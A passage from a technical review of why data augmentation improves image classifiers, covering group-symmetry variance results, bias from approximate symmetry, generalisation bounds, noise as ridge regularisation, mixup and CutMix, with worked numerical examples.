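On the coloured digits, 74.1% is almost the best possible result from shape alone, since a quarter of the labels are random errors. Applying all the listed augmentations together did worse than no augmentation in two of the three tests, although it supplied the most varied inputs. Ilse and colleagues suggest that some combinations destroy features of the object itself. Rotation alone sharply reduced accuracy on the pictures, even though rotating a horse does not change its label, probably because animals and people are usually upright. The researchers conclude that "label-preserving" does not adequately describe a good augmentation.

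The method gets around the impossibility result because the domain labels supply the missing information. It still depends on a sensible list of candidate transformations, since one that blanked out the whole image would make the domains hardest to tell apart. Ilse and colleagues acknowledge that in real applications it is usually impossible to check whether an augmentation alters all of h_d or leaves h_y unchanged. However, a policy doesn't have to be perfect. In a simulation with five features of each kind, adding noise to at least three of the h_d features beat no augmentation even when the noise also affected h_y.

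In *An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation using Outcome Invariant Data Augmentation*, Akbar, Kilbertus and colleagues (2025) require only that the true outcome function give the same result for an input and its augmented copy, not domain labels or a full causal model. Training on the copies is then equivalent to a soft intervention, which modifies the process generating the inputs without fixing their values. For a linear model with Gaussian variables, they prove that this intervention never increases the error due to confounding and reduces it only if the augmentation perturbs the misleading features.

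For example, let the outcome be y = x₁ + c, where c is a hidden cause, and let a second feature be x₂ = c + e, where x₁, c and e are independent with variance 1. The second feature has no effect on y, but it is correlated with c, so least-squares regression gives it a weight of 1/2 even with infinitely many examples. Adding random noise of variance v to x₂ during training reduces the weight to 1/(2 + v), or 0.1 when v = 8.

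Akbar and colleagues therefore state their theorems for unlimited data, where every bound that shrinks with sample size is zero. In their experiments, they kept the augmented training set the same size as the original. Augmentation still improved the estimates in simulations with 2,048 examples, in a physical experiment in which a light sensor measured images on a laptop screen, and on coloured digits. These results are unusually clear evidence that augmentation can help without adding examples.

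But the same example shows why this cannot be the usual explanation of better accuracy on ordinary test images. If x₂ and c remain linked in the test data, reducing the weight from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the mean squared error from 0.5 to 0.82. The reduction helps only if the link breaks, in which case the error falls from 1.5 to 1.02. CIFAR-10's training and test images come from the same collection, so a background that often appears with dogs in the training images will generally do so in the test images too, and ignoring it should reduce accuracy.

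In that setting, augmentation can remove the accidental links, such as a lighting condition that happens to be more common among the training dogs than among dogs in general. Those links weaken as the training set grows, so the nuisance-factor account predicts that augmentation will help less on ordinary tests when there are more base examples. This broadly agrees with the exchange rates measured on CINIC-10.

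## Averaging over the symmetries of the data

Augmentation is easiest to analyse when it leaves the distribution of the data unchanged. Warmer colours or new backgrounds produce pictures that a camera would rarely take, so part of their effect comes from changing the distribution. When transformed examples are as likely as the originals, augmentation can only average out variation unrelated to the label, and there are formulas for the size of this benefit.

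### Groups, orbits and symmetric distributions

A group of transformations is a set that includes leaving the input unchanged, the reverse of every transformation in the set, and the result of doing any two in a row. Rotations of an image by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees form a group of four, and mirroring the image and leaving it unchanged form a group of two. The orbit of an image is the set of images you get by applying each transformation in the group to it.

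A distribution is exactly symmetric under a group of transformations if every transformed example, with its label kept, is as likely as the original. This is a stronger condition than keeping the label correct. Turning a photograph of a horse upside down keeps its label correct, but photographs of horses are nearly always upright. Mirroring is much closer to an exact symmetry because horses face left about as often as right, although written words and clock faces break the symmetry. A molecule tumbling in a liquid has no preferred orientation, so the distribution of its orientations is exactly symmetric under rotation.

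### The same mean with a lower variance

Chen, Dobriban and Lee (2019), in *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation*, calculated what averaging over an orbit does. Let f be any number computed from an example x, such as the loss of a fixed model. Its orbit average is

f̄(x) = E_g[ f(gx) ],

where g is a random transformation, each equally likely. Augmented training does the same to the loss when the policy picks uniformly from a group. If the distribution is exactly symmetric, then for a random example X

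E[f̄(X)] = E[f(X)],

Var f(X) = Var f̄(X) + E_X[ Var_g f(gX) ].

To prove this, we draw X and g independently. By symmetry, gX has the same distribution as X, so f(gX) has the same mean and variance as f(X). Averaging f(gX) over g gives f̄(X), so f̄(X) has the same mean as f(X). The variance of f(gX) is the variance of f̄(X) plus the average over X of the variance over g, which are the two terms on the right of the second equation. The average variance cannot be negative, so the variance of f̄(X) is at most that of f(X).

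Chen and colleagues compare this with the Rao–Blackwell theorem, a classical result that averaging over details that carry no information about the quantity of interest improves an estimate. Here the irrelevant detail is which version of an image happened to be in the data.

### Why doubling the data can be worth nothing

Let x be a draw from the standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and variance 1 and is symmetric under a change of sign. For every draw x, augmentation adds −x to the dataset, which doubles its size. The table shows how this affects estimates of the mean of three quantities.

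| Quantity | Variance per draw | Variance per draw with its copy | Ordinary draws that one augmented draw is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| x² | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| x² + x | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| x | 1 | 0 | Unlimited |

For x², the copy −x gives the same value as the original draw, so it adds nothing. For x² + x, averaging over the draw and its copy cancels the x term and leaves x² unchanged. For x alone, the two values always average to zero, which is the true mean, so one draw is enough.

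The value in each row is 2/(1 + ρ), where ρ is the correlation between f(x) and f(−x), which is 1, 1/3 and −1 in the three rows. Counting examples would give 2 in every row, which is correct only when ρ = 0, as it is for a new, independent draw. An augmented copy is therefore worth less than a new example when ρ is positive and more when it is negative.

The same principle applies to training, with the gradient of the loss in place of f. Chen and colleagues prove that, for a model with a fixed number of parameters and a growing number of examples, augmentation lowers the variance of the fitted parameters by an amount that depends on how much the gradient varies within each orbit. If every model close to the best one already ignores mirroring, an image and its mirror image give the same gradient, and augmenting with mirror images does not lower the variance. Chen and colleagues also prove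 that averaging never increases the Rademacher complexity of the losses, so the corresponding bound on the error never gets looser.

### The bias from approximate symmetry

If the data are only roughly symmetric, the orbit average generally has a different mean from the original quantity, and more examples do not remove this bias. Chen and colleagues describe the result as a trade-off between lower variance and higher bias. The bias depends on the Wasserstein distance between the data and their transformed copies, which measures how far probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other.

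Suppose the normal distribution above has a mean of 0.1 instead of 0. Adding −x to the sample for every draw x still gives an estimate of exactly 0, with a squared error of 0.01. The plain average of n draws has an expected squared error of 1/n, so augmentation has the lower expected error with fewer than 100 draws and the higher one with more. Geiping and colleagues measured the same pattern on CINIC-10, where strong policies lost their benefit as the base set grew. Bias would also explain why upside-down copies helped much less than mirror images in their experiments, since upside-down photographs are much less like the test images.

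### How many transformations are enough

Groups can be too large to use in full. Ten points can be listed in about 3.6 million orders, and there are infinitely many rotations. In *Data Augmentation*, Tahmasebi, Weber and Jegelka (2026) calculated how much of the benefit a random selection of transformations provides.

In a simple kind of regression, the model is a weighted sum of r fixed functions. To set each weight, the method multiplies the function's value by the observed outcome and averages over the n examples. Each weight has a squared error of order 1/n, so the total error is of order r/n.

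If the true function is invariant, most of those r directions contribute only error. Let r_inv be the dimension of the space of invariant functions in the model class. For polynomials in x up to degree 9, r is 10. Only the even powers (including the constant) are invariant under a change of sign, so r_inv is 5. Averaging over the whole group removes the error in the non-invariant directions and leaves an error of order r_inv/n.

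Now draw a random set S of transformations and apply all of them to every example. Tahmasebi and colleagues prove that the expected error is of order

r_inv/n + r/(n·|S|),

and that this can't be improved by more than a constant factor. The extra term stops mattering once S contains about r/r_inv transformations, however large the group is.

The table gives the error, and the number of unaugmented examples needed to match it, for r = 1,000, r_inv = 50 and n = 10,000, ignoring constants.

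| Transformations of each example | Augmented examples | Error | Equivalent unaugmented examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 0.1 | 10,000 |
| 5 | 50,000 | 0.025 | 40,000 |
| 20 | 200,000 | 0.010 | 100,000 |
| 100 | 1 million | 0.006 | 167,000 |
| 1,000 | 10 million | 0.0051 | 196,000 |
| The whole group | Size of group × 10,000 | 0.005 | 200,000 |

The full benefit of augmentation is worth 200,000 unaugmented examples. About 20 transformations bring the error within a factor of two of its limit. Ten million augmented examples are worth only about twice as much as 200,000. Geiping and colleagues saw a similar levelling off in real networks, where 16 fixed copies of each image gave most of the benefit of making new copies each time the image was used.

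Two stronger goals need more transformations. Using one random set for every invariant function the model might need to learn raises the required number by a logarithmic factor, here from 20 to about 140. Tahmasebi and colleagues prove that, if the model class is rich enough, exact invariance requires averaging over every transformation in a finite group. For example, suppose we average a model's outputs over rotations of 0 and 90 degrees. For an upright image, this averages the outputs at 0 and 90 degrees. For the same image turned by 90 degrees, it averages those at 90 and 180 degrees, so the two results generally differ. A model can therefore get nearly all the statistical benefit of a symmetry without being exactly invariant.

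The theorem requires the true function to be invariant, which the paper states only for its later results. Otherwise the error includes a part that shrinks as S grows but not as n grows. The method is also unusually simple, because its fitted function is an average of contributions from separate examples. Augmenting the data by S therefore gives exactly the same result as training on the originals and then averaging the fitted function over S, which is not true of neural networks.

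### Three sources of the generalisation gap

Bouyahia and colleagues prove a bound on the gap between a model's training loss and its loss on new data, without requiring exact symmetry. Their proof uses two intermediate losses. One is the model's expected loss on new augmented examples, and the other is its loss on the base examples, averaged over every transformation the policy can produce. These split the gap into three differences, each of which gives one term of the bound.

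The distribution-shift term bounds the difference in loss between new ordinary examples and new augmented ones. The term for dependence on the training data bounds the difference in loss between new augmented examples and augmented versions of the base examples. The sensitivity term accounts for the error from using only k sampled transformations.

If the data are exactly symmetric and training applies the whole group to every example, the first and last terms are zero, leaving only the dependence on the training data. Bouyahia and colleagues prove that, for exactly symmetric data, averaging the loss over orbits never increases the information the model retains about an example. In this account, augmentation helps by making the model depend less on each base example, while the number of base examples in the formula stays the same.

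They define the group diameter, their measure of a policy's strength, as

Δ = max_z E_g[ d(z, gz) ],

where d(z, gz) is the distance between an input and its transformed version. Their abstract calls this the maximal perturbation, which would not depend on how often the policy applies a transformation. The formula, however, takes the maximum only over inputs and averages over the transformations. A policy that rotates 10% of images by 60 degrees therefore has one-ninth the diameter of a policy that rotates 90% of them.

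The distribution shift and the sensitivity both have explicit upper bounds that depend on the diameter Δ. For example, the KL divergence between the original and augmented distributions is at most LΔ/c, where L measures how steeply the probability density changes within an orbit and c is the lowest value of the augmented density. Nobody knows L or c for photographs. There is no such formula for the dependence on the training data, only an informal argument that a larger diameter should reduce it. The advice to choose a moderate diameter relies on that argument.

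Their experiments used a small convolutional network on MNIST (handwritten digits) and FashionMNIST (clothing), with ten augmented copies of each image. At strength s, the policy rotated an image by up to 10 × s degrees and shifted it by up to a fraction s of its width and height. To estimate the KL divergence, they trained a classifier to tell original images from augmented ones, and used another network to estimate the information terms.

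On both datasets, the estimated bound and the measured gap rose steadily with the strength of the augmentation. Most of the rise in the bound came from the distribution shift, while the information terms stayed fairly flat. This is weak support for the claim that moderate augmentation tightens the bound, since a bound that only rises is lowest with no augmentation. The same thing happened in a simpler problem where every term could be calculated, estimating the mean of a normal distribution from copies with added noise. A rising gap need not mean a rising test error, because the gap compares ordinary test images with augmented training images. The estimated bound may also be lower than the real one, because the estimator approximates the information terms from below.

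### PAC-Bayes bounds and learned invariance

PAC-Bayes bounds apply to models chosen partly at random. We fix a probability distribution P over models before seeing the data, and training produces another distribution, Q. The bound depends on the training error of models drawn from Q and on KL(Q‖P)/n, where KL(Q‖P) measures how far Q is from P and n is the number of training examples.

*On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks* (Lyle, van der Wilk and colleagues, 2020) proves that a standard bound of this kind remains valid for exactly symmetric data when the augmented training loss replaces the ordinary one. The bound therefore holds even though copies of the same image are dependent, but n is still the number of base examples, and the bound is no lower than the one for training without augmentation. The paper also derives a tighter bound for augmentation, but it is not practical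 to compute.

A stronger result holds for feature averaging, which averages a network's outputs or internal features over all transformed versions of the input. Many different networks become identical after averaging, and merging them can reduce the KL term but never increase it. For example, a linear model might have two interchangeable inputs with weights of 3 and 1. If P and Q are normal distributions with variance 1, P centred on zero and Q on these weights, the KL term is (3² + 1²)/2 = 5. After averaging, both weights are 2, and the term falls to (2² + 2²)/2 = 4.

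Lyle and colleagues conclude that feature averaging is better than augmentation, which is better than using neither, and *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) repeats this ranking. The theorem only partly supports it, because it ranks upper bounds on the error rather than the errors themselves, and augmentation only ties with plain training on the bound that can be computed. In the mirroring experiments by Geiping and colleagues, an ordinary network trained with random mirroring beat the invariant networks on small and medium-sized training sets.

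Lyle and colleagues saw a similar problem with clothing images rotated by multiples of 90 degrees. Exact averaging during training gave less noisy gradients and a lower training loss, but the network overfitted. They recommend training with augmentation or with an average over a few sampled transformations, then averaging the predictions when the network is used.

They also computed bounds for three networks that classify household objects from laser scans. A scan is a list of points, and the order of the list does not matter. One network ignored the order completely, one partly, and one not at all.

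| Network | Training error | Test error | KL term | Bound on error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order matters | 0.2% | 65% | 24,957 | 1.75 |
| Partly ignores order | 17.2% | 24.8% | 1,992 | 0.67 |
| Ignores order | 24% | 24.5% | 944 | 0.53 |

The bound ranks the networks correctly, but a value of 1.75 is uninformative because the error cannot exceed 1. The partly invariant network tested almost as well as the fully invariant one, so the last decrease in the bound corresponds to very little real improvement. The experiment tested built-in invariance and used no augmented copies.

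Augmentation does not guarantee that a network becomes invariant. Lyle and colleagues prove that, for a linear model with a strictly convex loss, the best model on fully augmented data is exactly invariant if the transformations are also linear. They also trained a network on digits rotated by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. As training went on, its predictions varied less and less across the four rotations of a new digit, but more and more across those of a clothing image, so it had not learned to ignore rotation in general.

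### When plain augmentation is not the best method

The results of Chen and Lyle and their colleagues assume that transformed examples are as likely as the originals. In *A Theory of PAC Learnability under Transformation Invariances*, Shao, Montasser and Blum (2022) assume only that the correct label stays the same throughout each orbit, so all the natural images might be upright, for instance. For problems with two labels, they ask how many examples guarantee a small error with high probability, whatever the distribution.

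Their analysis adapts the VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that the models can label in every possible way. For the VC dimension across orbits, that set can contain only one input from each orbit. Suppose a class of models can label 1,000 upright images and their quarter turns, 4,000 images in total, in any way. On these images, its ordinary VC dimension is 4,000 and its dimension across orbits is 1,000. If some model in the class is correct on both the natural images and their transformed copies, the guarantee for augmentation depends on the smaller number, so it requires about a quarter as many examples, apart from logarithmic factors.

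Augmentation can still waste information, because it applies the symmetry only to the training examples. Shao and colleagues show this with an artificial model class. Every model in it labels exactly 100 of the numbers from 1 to 200 as "1" and every other number, including the negatives, as "0". Changing a number's sign does not change its correct label. Suppose only the 100 numbers from 1 to 200 whose correct label is "0" ever occur.

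After seeing 50 of these, augmented training must still choose a model from the class. That model labels 100 of the 150 unseen positive numbers as "1", so a random choice mislabels about 33 of the other 50 of these. A learner that also applies the symmetry to the test input makes no mistakes, even without training data, because every model labels −x as "0" and x must have the same label by symmetry. Shao and colleagues construct a method that uses the test input's orbit in this way and prove that it needs close to the smallest possible number of examples.

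Augmentation can also do harm if the model class contains a model that is correct on natural data but none that is also correct on the transformed copies. Suppose that every land bird in a dataset appears on land and every water bird on water, and that the class contains only two models. Both look only at the background, and one has the labels swapped. A single labelled photograph is enough to identify the right model. If augmentation also puts each bird on the other background, both models are wrong on exactly half the images, and the augmented data give no basis for choosing between them.

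The swap does not change any bird's species, so it is a label-preserving augmentation in the usual sense. It hurts because these models can't recognise birds and the link between bird and background also holds in the test data. For such cases, Shao and colleagues prove that the best methods must track which examples are original and which are copies, which ordinary augmented training does not do.

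### Where photographs and deep networks break the assumptions

Cropping is not part of any group, because no transformation can restore the discarded edges. Brightening can't be reversed either, because it pushes light pixels to the maximum value, where different originals become indistinguishable. Rotations of up to 15 degrees can be reversed, but they don't form a group, because two 15-degree turns make a 30-degree turn, which is outside the range. Completing the group means allowing every angle, including the half turn that makes a six look like a nine.

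Chen and colleagues point out that the variance result holds even when the transformations do not form a group, provided that they leave the data distribution unchanged. Crops and colour changes usually fail this condition too, because they produce off-centre subjects and tints that are rare in real photographs. The variance formula still describes part of their effect, but they also introduce a bias, which has to be measured experimentally for each policy.

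Deep networks violate the assumptions about the model. The exact formula that Chen and colleagues derive for fitted parameters holds when the number of parameters stays fixed as the number of examples grows, but image networks often have far more parameters than training images. Another of their results requires a strongly convex loss, which has a single lowest point, but the loss of a deep network has many. The theorems of Shao and colleagues cover any model class, but they assume that training finds a model that fits the augmented data. They do not account for learning rates and gradient noise, which affected accuracy in the experiments with several copies per batch.

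Adding random noise violates the symmetry condition for every dataset, because noise always spreads a distribution out. As Chen and colleagues note, noisy copies can therefore never have exactly the same distribution as the originals.

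## Gains from noise, masked images and mixed images

Adding random noise, blanking out squares and blending two photographs all produce images that no camera would take, so these augmentations cannot work by averaging over a symmetry of the data. They can still improve accuracy on ordinary images. Noise is the easiest to analyse because in linear regression its only effect is to add one term to the loss.

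### Noise as a penalty on the weights

Suppose a linear model predicts y as w·x, and each use of an example adds fresh Gaussian noise ε, with mean 0 and variance σ², to every number in the input. The squared error on one noisy copy is

(y − w·(x + ε))² = (y − w·x)² − 2(y − w·x)(w·ε) + (w·ε)².

Averaged over the noise, the middle term is zero and the last is σ²|w|², where |w|² is the sum of the squared weights. The total over n examples is

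Σᵢ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ)² + nσ²|w|².

Training on endless noisy copies therefore gives the same weights as training on the n base examples with a penalty on large weights, a method called ridge regression.

A least-squares model with a single weight w, fitted to data with n = 100, Σx² = 100 and Σxy = 80, has a best weight of 80/100 = 0.8. Adding noise with σ = 0.5 to the inputs adds a penalty of 25w², which lowers the best weight to 80/125 = 0.64. Adding 25 invented examples with x = 1 and y = 0 would have the same effect. An unlimited supply of noisy copies is therefore equivalent to a fixed amount of evidence that the weight is zero.

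The noise contains no information about y, but the penalty can still improve predictions. Suppose the true weight is 0.5 and the labels contain random errors with a standard deviation of 3. Estimates from repeated samples of 100 examples then average 0.5 with a variance of 9/100 = 0.09, so an estimate of 0.8 is not unusual. The penalty multiplies every estimate by 0.8, which cuts the variance to 0.058 but moves the average to 0.4, adding a squared bias of 0.01. The expected squared error falls from 0.09 to 0.068.

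The gain depends on the true weight being small. If the weight were 1, the noise would raise the expected error from 0.09 to 0.098. As with approximate symmetry, more data also removes the gain, because it reduces the variance but not the bias. With a true weight of 0.5, this noise increases the expected error when there are more than 324 examples.

*Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (Bishop, 1995) extended the result to neural networks. For weak noise, the average loss is the ordinary loss plus σ² times the sum of two terms. The first contains the squared slopes of the network's output with respect to its inputs. The second multiplies the network's error by the curvature of its output, and averages out at the best solution if the data set is large. The remaining term penalises steep responses to small changes in the input. A network could be trained with this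 penalty directly, without noise.

### Cutout, mixup and CutMix

Adding noise to photographs helps models generalise only a little, but other unrealistic augmentations help much more. Cutout, which blanks out a random square of the image and keeps the label, lowered the error on CIFAR-10 in the AutoAugment experiments but raised it on images of house numbers.

Mixup, which Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017) introduced in *mixup*, also changes the label. It draws two training examples and a random number λ between 0 and 1, then blends the images pixel by pixel and the labels in the same proportion:

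x̃ = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ,  ỹ = λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ.

With λ = 0.7, blending a dog image and a cat image gives a faint cat superimposed on a dog, labelled 70% dog and 30% cat. The weight λ follows a Beta(α, α) distribution, which is uniform when α = 1. As α approaches 0, the blends approach ordinary images. The table gives test errors, or validation errors for ImageNet, where both versions also used cropping and mirroring.

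| Dataset and network | Without mixup | With mixup |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PreActResNet-18 | 5.6% | 4.2% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide-ResNet-28-10 | 3.8% | 2.7% |
| CIFAR-100, PreActResNet-18 | 25.6% | 21.1% |
| CIFAR-100, Wide-ResNet-28-10 | 19.4% | 17.5% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, 90 epochs | 23.5% | 23.3% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, 200 epochs | 23.6% | 22.1% |

CutMix combines masking and mixing. It cuts a rectangle out of one image, pastes it into another at the same place, and mixes the labels in proportion to area. If a patch from a cat photograph covers 30% of a dog photograph, the label is the same as for the blend above, even if the patch shows only carpet. According to *CutMix* (2019), the method raised ImageNet accuracy by 2.28 points for a ResNet-50 and 1.70 points for a ResNet-101, and cut the CIFAR-100 error by 1.98 points to 14.47%. Networks pretrained with CutMix also did better at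 object detection, whereas He and colleagues found that pretraining with mixup throughout made detection worse.

### The label rule matters more than the blends

Mixup can create distinct inputs from about 1.25 billion pairs of CIFAR-10 training images. To test how much these inputs matter by themselves, Zhang, Cisse and colleagues trained a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with several alternatives to mixup, each at two strengths of weight decay. One alternative, label smoothing, leaves the images unchanged and moves a little of each label's probability to the other classes.

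| Training | Error, weak weight decay | Error, strong weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.53% | 5.18% |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.05 | 5.53% | 5.04% |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.2 | 7.16% | 7.24% |
| Label smoothing of 0.05 | 5.25% | 5.02% |
| Blended images, label of the dominant image | 5.17% | 5.72% |
| Mixup | 4.24% | 4.68% |

The last two rows use the same kind of blended image and differ only in the label. Blending the labels as well as the images cut the error by about a percentage point, so the number of distinct inputs can't explain that part of the gain. Blending images within one class, which leaves the label unchanged, gave about as high an error as in the second-last row. Ordinary training did better with strong weight decay, while mixup did better with weak weight decay, as one would expect if mixup already has some of the same effect as weight decay.

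Mixup also made false labels harder to memorise. When half the CIFAR-10 labels were replaced with random ones, an ordinary network ended up reproducing over 99% of the corrupted labels and had a test error of 44.6%. A mixup network with α = 32, which keeps most blends close to half and half, reproduced only 14.3% of them and had a test error of 12.7%.

### What mixup penalises

A blend is a step from one image towards another. Let t = 1 − λ be the length of the step, and suppose that a network f with one output already fits image i exactly. For a short step, the squared error on the blend is approximately

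t² · [ (yⱼ − yᵢ) − ∇f(xᵢ)·(xⱼ − xᵢ) ]².

The second part of the bracket is the change in output from image i to image j, estimated from the network's slope at i. If the two images have the same label, mixup penalises any such change. If the labels differ, it penalises any departure from the difference between the labels. Noise penalises slopes in all directions equally, whereas mixup acts along the lines between training images. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues likewise describe mixup as penalising gradients towards other training points. Their mixup network had smaller gradients between CIFAR-10 images, and it less often predicted a class that neither of the blended images belonged to.

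In linear regression with an intercept, this penalty does not change the fit. The error on a blend is the same blend of the two original errors, so the line that fits the originals best also fits the blends best. Mixup matters only when the model or the loss is curved. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) works through a small case with two inputs, −1 and 1, whose labels are positive 25% and 75% of the time. An S-shaped logistic curve with a slope parameter of ln 3, about 1.10, matches both frequencies. But between the two points the blended labels follow a straight line and the curve doesn't, so the best slope under mixup is about 1.09, only 1% smaller.

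The penalty can also conflict with the data. If one class has examples at 0 and 2 and the other has an example at 1, blending the first two equally gives an example at 1 with the wrong label. *Towards Understanding the Data Dependency of Mixup-style Training* (2021) gives an example in which the model that minimises the mixup loss does not minimise the ordinary training loss, and proves that this conflict does not occur under mild conditions on the data.

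Blended labels also keep the training loss above zero. The cross-entropy cannot fall below 0.61 for a label that is 70% dog and 30% cat, and this minimum averages 0.5 when λ is uniform and the two classes differ. Part of mixup's high training loss, which Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues would count as diversity, therefore comes from its labels. *Over-training with Mixup May Hurt Generalization* (2023) warns that training with mixup for too long can make test results worse.

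### Averages and penalties for other transformations

Dao, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *A Kernel Theory of Modern Data Augmentation*, asked what an arbitrary policy does to a classifier that takes a weighted sum of fixed features φ(x). Expanding the loss around the average features ψᵢ of all the transformed versions of example i gives approximately

(1/n) Σᵢ [ ℓ(w·ψᵢ; yᵢ) + ½ ℓ″ · Var_T( w·φ(T(xᵢ)) ) ],

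where ℓ″ is the curvature of the loss. For squared error the formula is exact.

The first term in Dao and colleagues' expansion replaces each example's features with their average over its transformed versions. If a feature is 1 for dogs facing left and 0 for dogs facing right, averaging it over each image and its mirror image gives ½ for every dog, so the feature no longer distinguishes direction. The second term penalises weights that make the output vary between versions of the same example. For squared and logistic loss, this penalty does not depend on the labels. They conclude that "regularization is only part of the story", because averaging the features is not a penalty. Their expansion assumes that the transformations change the features only a little.

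Balestriero, Misra and LeCun (2022), in *A Data-Augmentation Is Worth A Thousand Samples*, worked out both terms for shifts, rotations, zooms and shears. Each of these moves pixel values around, which amounts to multiplying the list of pixels by a matrix. The average transformed image and the variance around it can then be computed exactly. The average of a randomly shifted photograph, for example, is a blurred copy of it. For a linear model with squared error, the penalty on one image is

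Σₖ vₖ (w·qₖ)²,

where the qₖ are the directions in which the transformations change that image and vₖ is the variance along each. Even strong transformations move an image in only a small number of directions, so the penalty leaves most of the model's weights free.

With these formulas, a linear model can be trained on the full effect of a policy without augmented copies. Balestriero and colleagues tested this on MNIST digits with random shifts. When there were few base examples, the model trained by formula did better than one trained on 50 sampled copies of each. The gain cannot come from additional inputs, because the model was trained only on the originals. Sampling copies is an inefficient way to estimate what the formula computes. A good estimate of the loss for a single image of 64 by 64 pixels required between 1,000 and 10,000 shifted copies. That is far more than the 16 copies that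 gave most of the benefit on CINIC-10, but estimating a loss precisely is a stricter goal than raising accuracy.

For a nonlinear network and small transformations, the same calculation leads to TangentProp, a 1991 method that penalises changes in a network's output as the input moves in the direction of a transformation. The formula also shows that, in a linear model, penalties on the size of weights can describe image augmentations if the penalty differs for each image and each direction. Some researchers had suggested that penalties on weight size could not describe them.

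### Strong and weak features

The direction of the penalty also decides when it does harm. Lin, Kaushik and colleagues (2022), in *The good, the bad and the ugly sides of data augmentation*, analysed linear models and compared noise with random masking, which sets each feature to zero with probability β and divides the others by 1 − β to preserve the average. Masking adds a penalty of

β/(1 − β) · Σⱼ wⱼ² Σᵢ xᵢⱼ²,

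so a feature with large values carries a proportionally larger penalty. Noise penalises all the weights alike. The table applies both to two uncorrelated features with n = 100, σ = 0.5 and β = 0.2, and gives the factor by which each shrinks the fitted weight.

| Feature | Σx² | Noise | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 100 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Weak | 1 | 0.04 | 0.80 |

Noise nearly removes weak features. That helps if the signal is in the strong features, as it often is, because the weak ones then contribute mainly random error. Masking treats the data as if every feature were equally strong. Lin, Kaushik and colleagues show that this lowers the variance but raises the bias, and that the bias does not vanish when there are many more features than examples. They also prove that cutout behaves much like masking with the same fraction of features hidden, as long as the hidden stretch is short.

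Distortions from augmentation harm classification less than regression. For example, an augmentation that doubled every input would halve the fitted weights and spoil a regression, but it would not change the sign of the output, which decides between two classes. Hiding informative features less often than the others also helped, in theory and in simulations. This agrees with Zheng and colleagues' advice not to alter task factors.

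In their simulations, unaugmented least squares with 128 features had its worst test error at about 128 examples, where the model can only just fit them all and needs extreme weights to do so. With k fixed copies of each example, this error peak moved to about 128/k examples, as if the copies were real examples. The peak almost disappeared when k exceeded 8, and disappeared completely when the model was trained on the average over all transformations.

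The penalty from augmentation can affect the solution even when it is extremely weak. When there are more features than examples, infinitely many sets of weights fit the data perfectly, and the choice of augmentation determines which one training reaches. As the noise shrinks to zero, the solution approaches the perfect fit with the smallest sum of squared weights. As masking shrinks to zero, the solution instead approaches the perfect fit that minimises the same sum with each squared weight multiplied by its feature's variance.

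### Mirrored copies of rotated photographs

Geiping and colleagues tested augmentations that were unrelated to how the data varied. They took one photograph from each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and rotated it through every angle to make all the images for that class. They then trained a ResNet-18 on some of the angles and tested it on others. No rotation can produce a mirrored or cropped version of a photograph, so these copies lay outside the distribution of both the training and the test data.

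Both augmentations nevertheless reduced the test error, and cropping, which makes many more different copies, reduced it by far the most. Cropping was also especially useful in a harder test on rotations of new photographs from the same ten classes. The first test didn't require the network to ignore mirroring or cropping, since no test image was mirrored or cropped, so matching the invariances of the data can't explain the gain. The theory of symmetric distributions doesn't cover the result either. The experiment doesn't distinguish between the remaining explanations. Cropping supplies more distinct inputs, but it also forces the network to recognise a picture from its parts, which may help at an unfamiliar angle.

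### Augmentation instead of weight decay and dropout

If augmentation acts as a penalty, it might replace the usual regularisers. Hernández-García and König (2018), in *Data augmentation instead of explicit regularization*, trained three types of network on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, with and without weight decay and dropout. "Light" augmentation meant mirroring and shifts of up to 10%. Heavier augmentation added rotation, scaling, shearing and changes of contrast and brightness. The first two numeric columns give the average relative gain in accuracy over a network with neither augmentation nor regularisers. The last two give the share of its full-data accuracy that each network kept when trained on only 10% of the images.

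| Augmentation | Gain, no regularisers | Gain, with regularisers | Kept, no regularisers | Kept, with regularisers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3.0% | 58.7% | 58.8% |
| Light | 8.5% | 7.9% | 67.6% | 60.9% |
| Heavier | 8.7% | 7.9% | 68.7% | 61.4% |

Augmentation alone did much better than weight decay and dropout alone, and adding them brought no further gain on average. The small differences between 8.5% and 7.9% mean little, because the results varied by several points between networks and datasets. The results for 10% of the data are weaker evidence than they look, since the researchers kept the regulariser settings that earlier work had tuned for the full data, and they acknowledge that retuning might have removed the difference. However, the other training settings came from regularised networks, which put the unregularised ones at a disadvantage.

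Hernández-García and König argue that augmentation should not count as an explicit regulariser, because it adds knowledge about images and does not reduce the range of functions a network can represent. Weight decay only restricts the weights, regardless of the data. Their argument fits the CIFAR-10 ablations, where Gaussian noise, the augmentation most like weight decay, helped least.

### Whether "regularisation" explains the gain

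Many researchers use "regularisation" for anything that reduces overfitting. In that sense, saying that augmentation works by regularising only repeats that it improves results on new data. A formula for the penalty is more informative because its predictions could turn out to be wrong. It predicts the weight of 0.64 in the regression example, the sample size at which noise stops helping, and mixup's lack of effect on a fitted line.

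The formulas also depend on the policy. Noise, masking, shifts and mixup penalise different things. On the same photographs, noise with σ = 0.2 raised the error by more than a point, while mixup lowered it by more than a point. Both are called regularisers, but the important difference is whether the correct answer depends on the directions they penalise. A policy also changes the average input, so part of its effect is not a penalty.

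The most direct test would be to train a deep network with the penalty and no augmented copies, and see whether it does as well as one trained with augmentation. The two methods are identical for linear models. For deep networks, the known formulas for the penalty hold only for small changes to the input, so they don't cover mirroring, which changes nearly every pixel of a photograph.

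## Texture, shape and the classes that lose accuracy

Formulas for the penalty cannot predict what a deep network learns from a tight crop or a new texture, so researchers have tested which properties of a picture trained networks use. These properties depend on the augmentation policy, which may make unreliable a property that identifies a particular class.

### Photographs restyled as paintings

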